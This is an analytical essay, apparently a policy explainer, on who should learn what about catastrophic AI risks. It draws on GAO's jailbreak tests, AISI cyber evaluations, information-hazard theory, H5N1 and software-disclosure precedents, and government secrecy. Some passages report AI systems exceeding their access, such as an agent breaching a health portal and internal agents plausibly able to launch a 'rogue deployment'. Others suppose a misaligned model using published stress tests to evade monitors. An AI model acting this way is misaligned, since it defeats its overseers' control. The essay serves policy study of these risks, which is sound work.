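# Disclosure dilemmas in governing catastrophic AI risk

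## What safety information exists and who holds it

Safety information is anything that bears on how likely an AI system is to cause mass casualties or very large damage, or on how severe the harm would be. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of it, and government security agencies hold much of the rest. Both have reasons to withhold it, some that protect the public and some that protect only the holder. Disclosure dilemmas arise when a company, a government or an outside evaluator must decide who should learn what about these catastrophic risks.

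In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested four chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They asked two for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards activated on all four, but the investigators bypassed them every time, in less than twelve hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though its staff had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

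The four companies need the prompts because they cannot easily find the fault without them. Legislators and regulators need to know whether the weakness is general and whether the repairs work. Members of the public may want to know which chatbot gave which plan. Full publication would meet all these needs, but it would also give attackers the bypass methods. If GAO had told only the companies, everyone else would have had to take the repairs on trust (all four companies told GAO that their products had already improved). A confidential report to a regulator reaches people with the power to act, but its value depends on how well they can understand it and keep it secure.

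GAO published a summary but withheld the prompts, the methods and the name of the platform behind each result. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. It also objected that GAO had set no baseline for measuring how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could find anyway. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for a comparison between platforms. Readers of the summary can therefore learn that all four sets of safeguards failed at least once, but little about how much that matters.

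### The kinds of safety information

Capability test results show what a model can do in a dangerous field. Developers produce most of them, and independent evaluators and government institutes produce others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, a result published in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Assessments of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model, often before or without public release, are harder to obtain. The developer's own staff normally carry them out. In one exception, the non-profit evaluator METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

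Incidents are events in which a system did harm or came close. The developer often learns of them first, but a victim may instead. In 2026, for example, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Near misses have no victim to report them, so outsiders depend on the developer to record them. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

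A developer's engineers know how its safeguards are designed and where they are weak, as do the outsiders it allows to attack them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies have also given the US and UK government institutes access to their models, classifiers (the filters that screen requests and answers) and training data, according to CyberScoop. The paper distinguishes such safeguards from alignment practices, the training methods that shape how a model behaves. Describing a filter in detail is riskier than describing alignment practices, which a developer can usually do without exposing a particular weakness.

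Security posture is how well a developer is defended against theft and sabotage, especially theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes encryption standards, access controls, staff screening and reports of past leaks among the items a developer could report. Security staff and penetration testers produce this information. Research leaders and executives produce training plans, which cover the computing power, data and objectives of the next training run, and forecasts of what the resulting model will be able to do. One forecast that became public was Google's warning that Gemini could reach a "critical capability level" in cybersecurity within a few months, cited in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*.

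States hold safety information that no company can readily produce. Intelligence services gather information about threats, such as which groups are seeking a weapon or trying to steal a model. Weapons laboratories know which steps in making a weapon are hard, and a tester without that knowledge may not be able to tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one. Governments also hold the results of their own tests. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an anonymous US official who said the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies. No government would publish the details of those vulnerabilities before fixing them.

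Governments sometimes also withhold details of how models are assessed. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models but does not plan to release the details. Some governments also have less access than others. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them.

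### From full publication to ignorance

Tiered disclosure is a middle option between full publication and secrecy. It gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding, usually by redacting passages before a wider audience sees a document. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme in which governments receive everything, including training plans, while independent experts and other developers receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers must contribute information to receive any. Kolt and colleagues concede that these categories overlap in practice, since a new alignment technique is both a safeguard and a commercially useful capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tiered disclosure, as one of the conditions for progress in estimating AI risk.

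Confidential reporting restricts access further. The holder gives the information to an authority that may use it but not publish it. Classification is stricter still, because a government restricts release by law on national security grounds. Finally, some information is unavailable to everyone because nobody has run the test that would produce it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer skipped a safety test or ran it and withheld the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them and no safety disclosure for 813. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* pointed out that the companies may have tested in private. American releases have raised the same doubt. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before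 publishing its safety results, and Transformer noted that outsiders could not tell during that time whether the company had done any safety testing.

Secrecy, ignorance, confidentiality and privacy are easy to mix up. Secrecy means that someone has information and deliberately keeps it from others. Ignorance can be unintentional, and only a duty to test would reduce it, not a duty to disclose. Confidentiality is a condition of sharing information. For example, Anthropic gave METR internal documents for a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk, and METR accepted limits on what it could pass on. Privacy is a person's claim over information about themselves, which matters when, for example, an incident report contains a user's conversations. A company that wants secrecy may well cite privacy or confidentiality, so it helps to ask whose interest a restriction serves.

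### Three aims in conflict

The dilemma consists of three aims, each reasonable, that pull against one another:

- the public can judge the risk;
- dangerous or valuable details do not spread;
- the people who hold the information stay willing to look for problems and report them.

Dangerous details are information hazards, true information that creates a risk when it spreads. Valuable details are often trade secrets, which earn their owner money only while rivals lack them.

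Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter rigorous testing. A bad result would lose the developer customers and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, and the easiest way to avoid bad results is to test less. This incentive would remain even if the law let developers redact their methods, which would allow the public to judge the results while giving attackers little information. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about companies that examine their own internal governance. Both present this as a plausible risk rather than a measured effect, and how much publication a law should require depends heavily on the size of that effect.

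If the law shielded developers from liability for what they report, they would have less to fear from looking for faults. If they also published their stress tests in full, anyone could check their work, but someone planning an attack could learn which tricks fooled a monitor. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might also read the tests. It could then use the same tricks to evade the safeguards.

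The third combination occurred in June 2026, when officials told CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The centre kept testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and OpenAI was calling for it to have more resources. Details stayed inside the government and a leading developer still wanted to work with the testers, but the public lost access to the results. The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research in November, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported.

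Safety findings can be withheld for reasons other than the risks of disclosing them. At a US government exercise in October 2024, researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but the completed report was never published. People familiar with the matter said that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some of the 139 methods may have needed redaction, but if the sources are right, that was not why the whole report was withheld.

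### Why internal deployment widens the gap

Anyone can examine a released model to some extent. GAO needed only customer accounts to run its tests, and the developers did not know about them. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that only a company's own staff can use, and they may not know that it exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator's authority over a system depends on facts such as its training compute, its capabilities and whether anyone has deployed it, but the regulator cannot compel the developer of an internal system to supply those facts until it has established that authority.

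Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by their "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. Internal use matters because a compromised or misaligned model doing these tasks could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the next model's training data. The definition includes models that are also sold to the public, because a customer who uses a model to write emails learns nothing about how the developer uses it to build a successor. Internal systems also change continuously, so a report tied to a product launch can miss months of use that never led to a product.

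Developers choose to release some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of development, that they reported a fourfold average gain in productivity, and that it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues want such disclosures to be routine, and they sort them into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Each kind of disclosure has drawbacks. For example, publishing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would help outsiders see how fast AI research is being automated, but it could also push rivals to speed up their own automation. They propose a high-level public report, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted evaluators, every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner.

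For a developer unwilling to answer everything, they pick out four questions that they think carry little burden or risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

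California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already provide for quarterly confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal deployments the summaries should contain. They accept that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their published safety frameworks create a written record that regulators can later use against them. That seems optimistic, because the record exposes a false claim only if the contrary facts become known, and for internal models, the developer holds those facts too.

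Direct access is a stronger check. The four companies in METR's pilot gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text those models write before answering, and non-public information about how staff used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). It published that conclusion and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to it, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. In that one exercise, the three aims were nearly compatible. But the companies took part by choice, and developers can limit independent evaluators' access or do without them, as Associated Press noted.

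## When publishing safety information increases risk

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that nuclear fission can power a bomb, which might be all a well-prepared team needs to hear. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent option among facts that are already public, which saves an attacker from searching through countless ways of doing harm. A working jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, is a data hazard, while a headline about chatbots planning a bombing is at most an attention hazard.

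Bostrom's catalogue is much wider than this. It also includes the risk that a rival obtains a company's intellectual property, that embarrassing facts damage a reputation and even, from a criminal's point of view, that the police learn where he is. A developer that hid a bad test result to protect its reputation could therefore correctly call the result an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A policy on publication needs a narrower category, information that would help someone do serious harm to the public, so that developers and others cannot cite safety to withhold information merely because releasing it would hurt them.

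Imagining a finding published without its method usually shows whether the reason for withholding it is security or the developer's own interests. A statement that a model's safeguards failed in nine of ten attempts would embarrass the developer and might drive away customers, but it would be of little use to an attacker. Officials reportedly shelved the US report on 139 ways around AI safeguards because it was politically inconvenient, which is not a security reason either.

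Embarrassment can still harm the public. Bostrom cites a study that found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. That may be a reason to keep some internal safety discussions private, but it is unrelated to attackers and does not apply to the test results under discussion.

### The argument for withholding

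The security case for withholding a detail has four premises:

1. The detail would help attackers.
2. Attackers do not already have it.
3. Defenders cannot make use of it faster than attackers can.
4. A narrower channel can carry it to the people who need it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out much of this reasoning for AI research papers. They called their conclusions tentative, and test results differ from research papers in some important ways.

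Publishing safety information can increase risk when the details would help attackers. An attacker has to find the information, understand it and have the means to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Scientific insights help skilled attackers most, code helps less skilled ones most, and trained weights most help people who cannot afford the computing power to train a model.

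Much safety information can be published without increasing risk, because it gives nobody a new ability. For example, a success rate on a hacking test does not teach anyone to hack. Anyone who wants to withhold a whole report therefore has to justify withholding each detail.

Publishing safety information can increase risk when attackers do not already have it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many potential attackers have less talent and computing power than the most capable ones. They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and argue that researchers should ask what decision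 they would want the whole field to follow. That is a good rule for a field that can act together, but it does little for one evaluator whose finding is already circulating.

The objection is stronger for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The research only combined simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one such jailbreak secret does little to stop an attacker who can assemble another.

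Publishing safety information can increase risk when defenders cannot use it faster than attackers. In software, defenders often can, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Security researchers also have a much older reason to distrust secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Its users should need to keep secret only a key, which they can change.

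Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that Kerckhoffs's principle allows a developer to hide a system's design but not to rely on hiding it for security. Hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attack harder, but any flaws are there whether or not anyone publishes them, and fewer people are looking for them. The principle is a strong objection to a developer refusing to describe its monitoring even in outline, because monitoring that an outline would defeat was already weak.

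But Kerckhoffs was setting a standard for designers, and someone who discovers a flaw in a system already in use faces a different decision. GAO's covert tests showed that current AI safeguards fall short of his standard. Publishing GAO's prompts would not have immediately improved those safeguards.

Shevlane and Dafoe give three reasons why publication may favour attackers more in AI than in software:

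- AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to patch than software, though Shevlane and Dafoe expect some countermeasure to work in many cases. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice.
- Detection may not fill the gap. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such text. When they filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Even a detector that works may be too expensive or intrusive to use, as with one that has to listen to everybody's calls.
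- The defenders are often large technology companies, which are the likeliest to discover the same thing independently and so gain less from reading about it.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. How far this applies to safety information in 2026 depends on the hazard. If a model finds flaws in ordinary software, ordinary patches can fix them, so the computer-security case for disclosure still holds. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also change the safeguards for every user at once, and Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of central fix as an advantage for defenders. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. Publishing weapons knowledge helps defenders even less, since, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a blueprint for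 a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Withholding a detail from attackers also withholds it from the people who could fix the problem, unless there is a narrower channel for reaching them. Such a channel may exist in policy but not in practice, or it may belong to a company that would prefer the finding to stay hidden. Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it.

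### One test result in five parts

The four premises can lead to different answers for different parts of a single finding. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

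Attackers learn from the mere existence of the result that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The hazard was small by then, because Anthropic had already presented the model as dangerous and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Defenders gain more than attackers do. They learn that they should stop postponing basic security work, and AISI used the occasion to recommend regular updates, access controls and comprehensive logging.

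The score adds precision by showing that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Governments and businesses can use such figures to judge how urgent the problem is. Outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims, as Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* did after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration. An attacker might use a ranking to choose a model, and in later tests AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But attackers can try any model they have access to, whereas most of the public cannot run a test like this. The score should therefore be public, and so should later results, such as a newer version of Mythos Preview finishing the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

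Readers cannot interpret the score without knowing some of the test design. AISI disclosed that its simulated networks had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts. It therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Leaving out those limits would have made the result look more alarming than it was, and publishing them does not help attackers.

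The main risk of publishing the complete test environment comes from developers rather than attackers. Developers could train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. Hall and colleagues discuss a related problem, that people tend to game metrics once they know them, and see no good parallel in computer security. Other evaluators benefit most from the complete environment because they can use it to repeat the test, so it makes sense to share it with them and keep it out of training data.

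Transcripts record what the model did at each step. Evaluators could use them to check that the model had completed the attack without exploiting a fault in the simulation, and Anthropic could use them to improve its safeguards. But a less skilled attacker might use the transcripts of the three successful runs as worked examples. AISI published no transcripts with its results and did not explain why. The four premises support giving the transcripts to Anthropic and trusted evaluators, and publishing a summary of any errors they find.

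Whether to publish the exploited weaknesses is the hardest question to answer in general. AISI built the network itself, so its flaws endanger nobody directly, but real organisations may have the same flaws. If a fix exists, publishing a list helps administrators check their systems and gives competent attackers little new information. If no fix exists, the details should go to the software's maker first and to the public later.

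### The H5N1 papers

Virologists faced this choice in 2011, with a more dangerous subject and no established procedure. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for how influenza spreads in people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board could advise but could not block publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

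In December 2011 the board voted unanimously for publication without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk of including them, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Its chair said the board did not mean to shut out people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for supplying the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

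No such arrangement emerged. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* published its paper that May, and *Science* followed later in the year. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. It had also learned, according to board member Ken Berns, that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to take on the job.

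Because both things changed together, we cannot tell from this case what the board would have done with a paper that was still alarming and had no channel for delivering the redacted details. The case does show that people can vote for redaction before anyone has worked out how to deliver what they redact. The decision also came late, since one of the lead scientists had already described his result at a conference, making the idea public before the board could consider the data.

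American policy moved the decision to an earlier stage, where the government would in effect decide whether anyone should create the information at all. Under a 2013 Department of Health and Human Services framework, officials reviewed certain H5N1 experiments before funding them, and approval required that the researchers expected to share the results broadly. Epstein points out that even the 2024 successor policy covers only government-funded research. AI companies pay for most of their own testing, so control over public funding would not reach them. A ban on dangerous tests would also keep developers from learning what their models can do. An evaluator can still decide before a test which records to keep and who will see them.

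### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software researchers have a working channel for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and then the finding becomes public. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports, arranged fixes among several companies and published advisories afterwards.

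The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch before attackers read about the flaw, and it stops the maker from suppressing the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional embargo before publication as a few months, while one of the students who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that it was often around one month. Hall and colleagues note that the security community still debates the timing and that the right timing depends on the case.

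The practice has become the accepted standard, but it depends on companies keeping their commitments. To show what can happen when companies threaten researchers or break their promises, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

### Why jailbreaks fit the model poorly

Barton-Cooper works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, and they think it fits poorly mainly because of how the companies handle reports.

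Researchers often have nowhere to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. This secrecy may still protect the public if the same technique works on a competitor's model, but the competitor then needs to know about it, and the agreements do not clearly allow the researcher to tell them. The companies also grade the severity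 of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and low grades are better for their reputations.

The companies could correct all of this, but it is less clear that they can fix jailbreaks on a schedule. Google defends excluding jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If developers can close a class of jailbreaks within months, an embargo works much as it does for software. If they can only block individual prompts while close variants keep working, publishing at the deadline gives attackers a working technique, and waiting for a complete fix delays publication indefinitely. Researchers have found many universal jailbreaks, which suggests that full fixes are still rare, at least at some companies.

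It can also be hard to work out whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals passages it memorised in training. The developer, the data's owner and the people described in the data all have a stake, and their interests may conflict.

Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model over a cyber jailbreak, the company opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks that requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay researchers and covers only cyber jailbreaks of that model.

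For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. University researchers took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI vulnerability reports to CERT/CC, but it relies on developers choosing to engage. Tiered reporting to a regulator would be another channel.

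Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would keep little information secret for long, even if fixes are slow. Researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, but they would continue to withhold full prompts and harmful outputs.

### What the argument justifies

The four premises can justify withholding a prompt, a transcript or an unpatched flaw, but they seldom justify hiding that a risk exists. People who do not know about a risk cannot prepare for it or ask for better safeguards, and attackers gain little from a general warning. Bostrom's idea hazards are an exception, because learning that something is possible can be what helps an attacker most. Naming a product with an unfixed flaw can also direct attackers to it. Both cases justify delaying disclosure, but only until a fix arrives or a deadline passes.

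The case for hiding the rules for judging a risk is even weaker, even if the public has no right to see them. These rules include the threshold for calling a result dangerous, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its severity criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Such criteria can describe a dangerous result without explaining how to produce one. If they stay secret and a developer reports that it found no severe jailbreaks, readers cannot tell whether its safeguards were strong or its definition of "severe" was narrow.

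By this standard, GAO was right to publish that all four chatbots had failed and to withhold the prompts and methods. Not revealing which chatbot produced which plan is harder to defend on security grounds, since attackers already knew that all four were vulnerable. The small number of trials was a better reason to withhold that information.

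## What the public is owed when the evidence is secret

Someone who agrees that GAO should have withheld its prompts may still ask what the public should get in their place. The usual argument that the public has a claim to something has three premises:

1. People exposed to a catastrophic risk have a claim to judge whether it is acceptable.
2. They cannot judge it without evidence.
3. An assurance from whoever holds the evidence is not itself evidence.

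If all three are true, a developer or agency that withholds evidence owes the public a substitute that is worth more than its word.

### Testing the accountability argument

The public's claim to judge a risk rests most firmly on democratic theory. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026) argues that people cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they do and why, and that secrecy shuts citizens out of decisions they should help make. But frontier developers are private companies, and private people impose some risks on strangers without asking, as every driver does. For driving, however, legislatures set speed limits and courts hear claims after a crash, so the public has judged the risk in general, though not for each journey. California's SB 53 makes developers report certain risks but does not settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and lawsuits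 after a catastrophe would do little for the people it killed.

The claim also extends beyond citizens, because a catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no say over a Californian company. These people's claim rests on their exposure to the risk rather than on a vote, and democratic theory offers less guidance on how they could exercise it. A claim to judge a risk is not a veto, since a majority may accept a risk that a minority rejects.

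Judging a risk requires evidence, but not everyone needs to see all of it. Few people could interpret a transcript of a model attacking a network, just as few could interpret the raw data from a drug trial. The evidence has to reach some people who have the skill to assess it and no stake in the answer, and everyone else needs to know who those people are and what they concluded. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar makes the related point that elections can check a government only if voters, or the incumbent's rivals, have the information to judge its performance.

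The premise about assurances is too strong. An assurance is evidence if the speaker would be less likely to give it when it was false. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think a model's safeguards have an even chance of working, and that the developer would be 95 per cent likely to call them sound if they worked and 90 per cent likely if they did not. By Bayes' rule, the developer's assurance should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. But if the developer would be only 10 per cent likely to give a false assurance, because outsiders would probably expose it, the assurance should raise your confidence to about 90 per cent.

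Honest developers benefit when outsiders can check their claims. The public needs good reason to believe the people who have seen the evidence, even though it may not need to see the evidence itself.

Governments often answer that secrecy is necessary. According to the Blog of the APA, defenders of this view treat political survival and effective government as democratic goods in their own right. Mokrosinska replies in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity does not make executive secrecy politically legitimate. A government could accept her conclusion and still keep a dangerous detail secret, but the need for secrecy would not release it from what it owes the public.

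### Secrets the public has agreed to

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) proposed that a government can legitimately keep a secret if it publicly makes the decision to do so. For example, drivers do not know which cars are unmarked police cars, but a legislature can openly debate whether the police should use them, and voters can object.

SB 53's confidential quarterly summaries roughly meet this condition, because California's legislature passed the rule in public. A company that decides in a board meeting to withhold a test result does not, however good its reasons, because nobody outside the company had a chance to disagree.

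*Secrecy and Separated Powers*, an article on the US president's privilege to withhold information, applies similar reasoning to rules that require openness. It argues that such rules should override claims of privilege when lawmakers have made the rules through a careful public process.

Thompson's condition is only as strict as the category of secrets the public approves. Voters might let officials hide "information that would help attackers", but they could not check whether a particular document fitted that description. A looser phrase, such as "national security", could cover almost anything.

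People also cannot debate a secret they do not know exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied to governments a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private dealings such as contracts. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists, as when an agency admits it is withholding photographs, but they do not suspect the existence of a deep secret. They can decide whether to look for a shallow secret or demand it, but no amount of vigilance protects the target of a deep one. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes, for example, that it is difficult to file a freedom-of-information request for a record you have never heard of.

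Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. He thinks governments can often justify keeping secrets, but that deep ones are much harder to justify. One of his remedies is to disclose in general terms that a secret exists. This does not help much if nobody can make the agency answer questions, because shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, as the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out.

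### A test result, an incident and a review procedure

If a developer dislikes the result of a test for dangerous capabilities and tells nobody, and no law or company policy mentions the test, the result is a deep secret. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, those results were somewhere in the middle of Pozen's scale, because outsiders suspected they existed but could not be sure. Developers could make such secrets shallow by listing every safety test they have run and marking the results they are withholding. This might discourage some testing, though less than publishing the scores would. Thompson's condition would also require lawmakers or regulators to decide publicly which results a developer may withhold.

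Hiding an incident can do more immediate harm, because people who do not know about it cannot protect themselves. A victim may reveal it, as Australia did with the breach of its health portal, but a near miss inside a company can stay a deep secret indefinitely. A confidential report to a regulator makes the secret less deep, because an official with different interests now knows it, but the public still does not. The regulator could tell the public how many reports it received and how serious they were.

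The White House's unpublished framework for assessing cyber risks is a shallow secret, since the press has reported that it exists. Without seeing the framework, the public cannot interpret an announcement that a model passed, just as it cannot when a developer's severity criteria are unpublished. The framework may also be worse than the withheld test result by Thompson's condition, because if it sets the rules for what officials may withhold, the decision about secrecy is itself secret. A secret is therefore not legitimate just because it is shallow, since people may know that it exists without having had any say in it.

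### Sagar's dilemma

Someone still has to check whether individual secrets deserve protection. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) doubts that anyone can do this for the US executive in a way the public could trust. Judges and legislators are the obvious candidates, but they lack the relevant information and cannot easily tell how much harm disclosure would do. Private briefings would give a few legislators some of that information, but the public could not see how well they were doing their job and would come to suspect them too, as a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books explains. The legislators could not clear themselves without breaking the secrecy. An official who reads a developer's confidential risk summary and announces that all is well faces the same dilemma, because the public cannot check the official's assurance any more than it could check the developer's.

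According to the CIA's review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar thinks whistleblowers and leakers, helped by the press, expose questionable intelligence activities more effectively than courts or Congress do. Inside Story adds that leaking is decentralised, so it avoids the tendency of regulators to side with the organisations they oversee. But leakers may have personal or partisan motives, and a lawful government cannot fully endorse leaking its secrets because doing so undermines the rule of law.

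Overseers can be open about their own work without revealing what they saw. They can publish what they asked for, what the holder of the evidence refused to share, and whether they agreed with the holder's conclusions. METR did something close to this when it published its finding on rogue deployments and said whether the companies had redacted anything important. Readers still had to trust METR, but they could see what it claimed to have checked.

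Governments can also choose overseers who distrust one another. A committee with members from opposing parties is harder to capture than a single friendly official, though its members may leak for political advantage. A fixed date for opening the files would also help, because overseers would know that others will eventually judge their work, but a catastrophe may happen before that date.

Sagar's argument is also about a government that controls almost all the relevant information. An AI company has less control, because a legislature can order it to hand over records and anyone can test a model it sells. The dilemma still applies in full to models a company uses only internally, and to any company whose secrets the government also wants to keep. The public still has to trust someone, but these replies give it better ways to decide whom.

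### The practical case for openness

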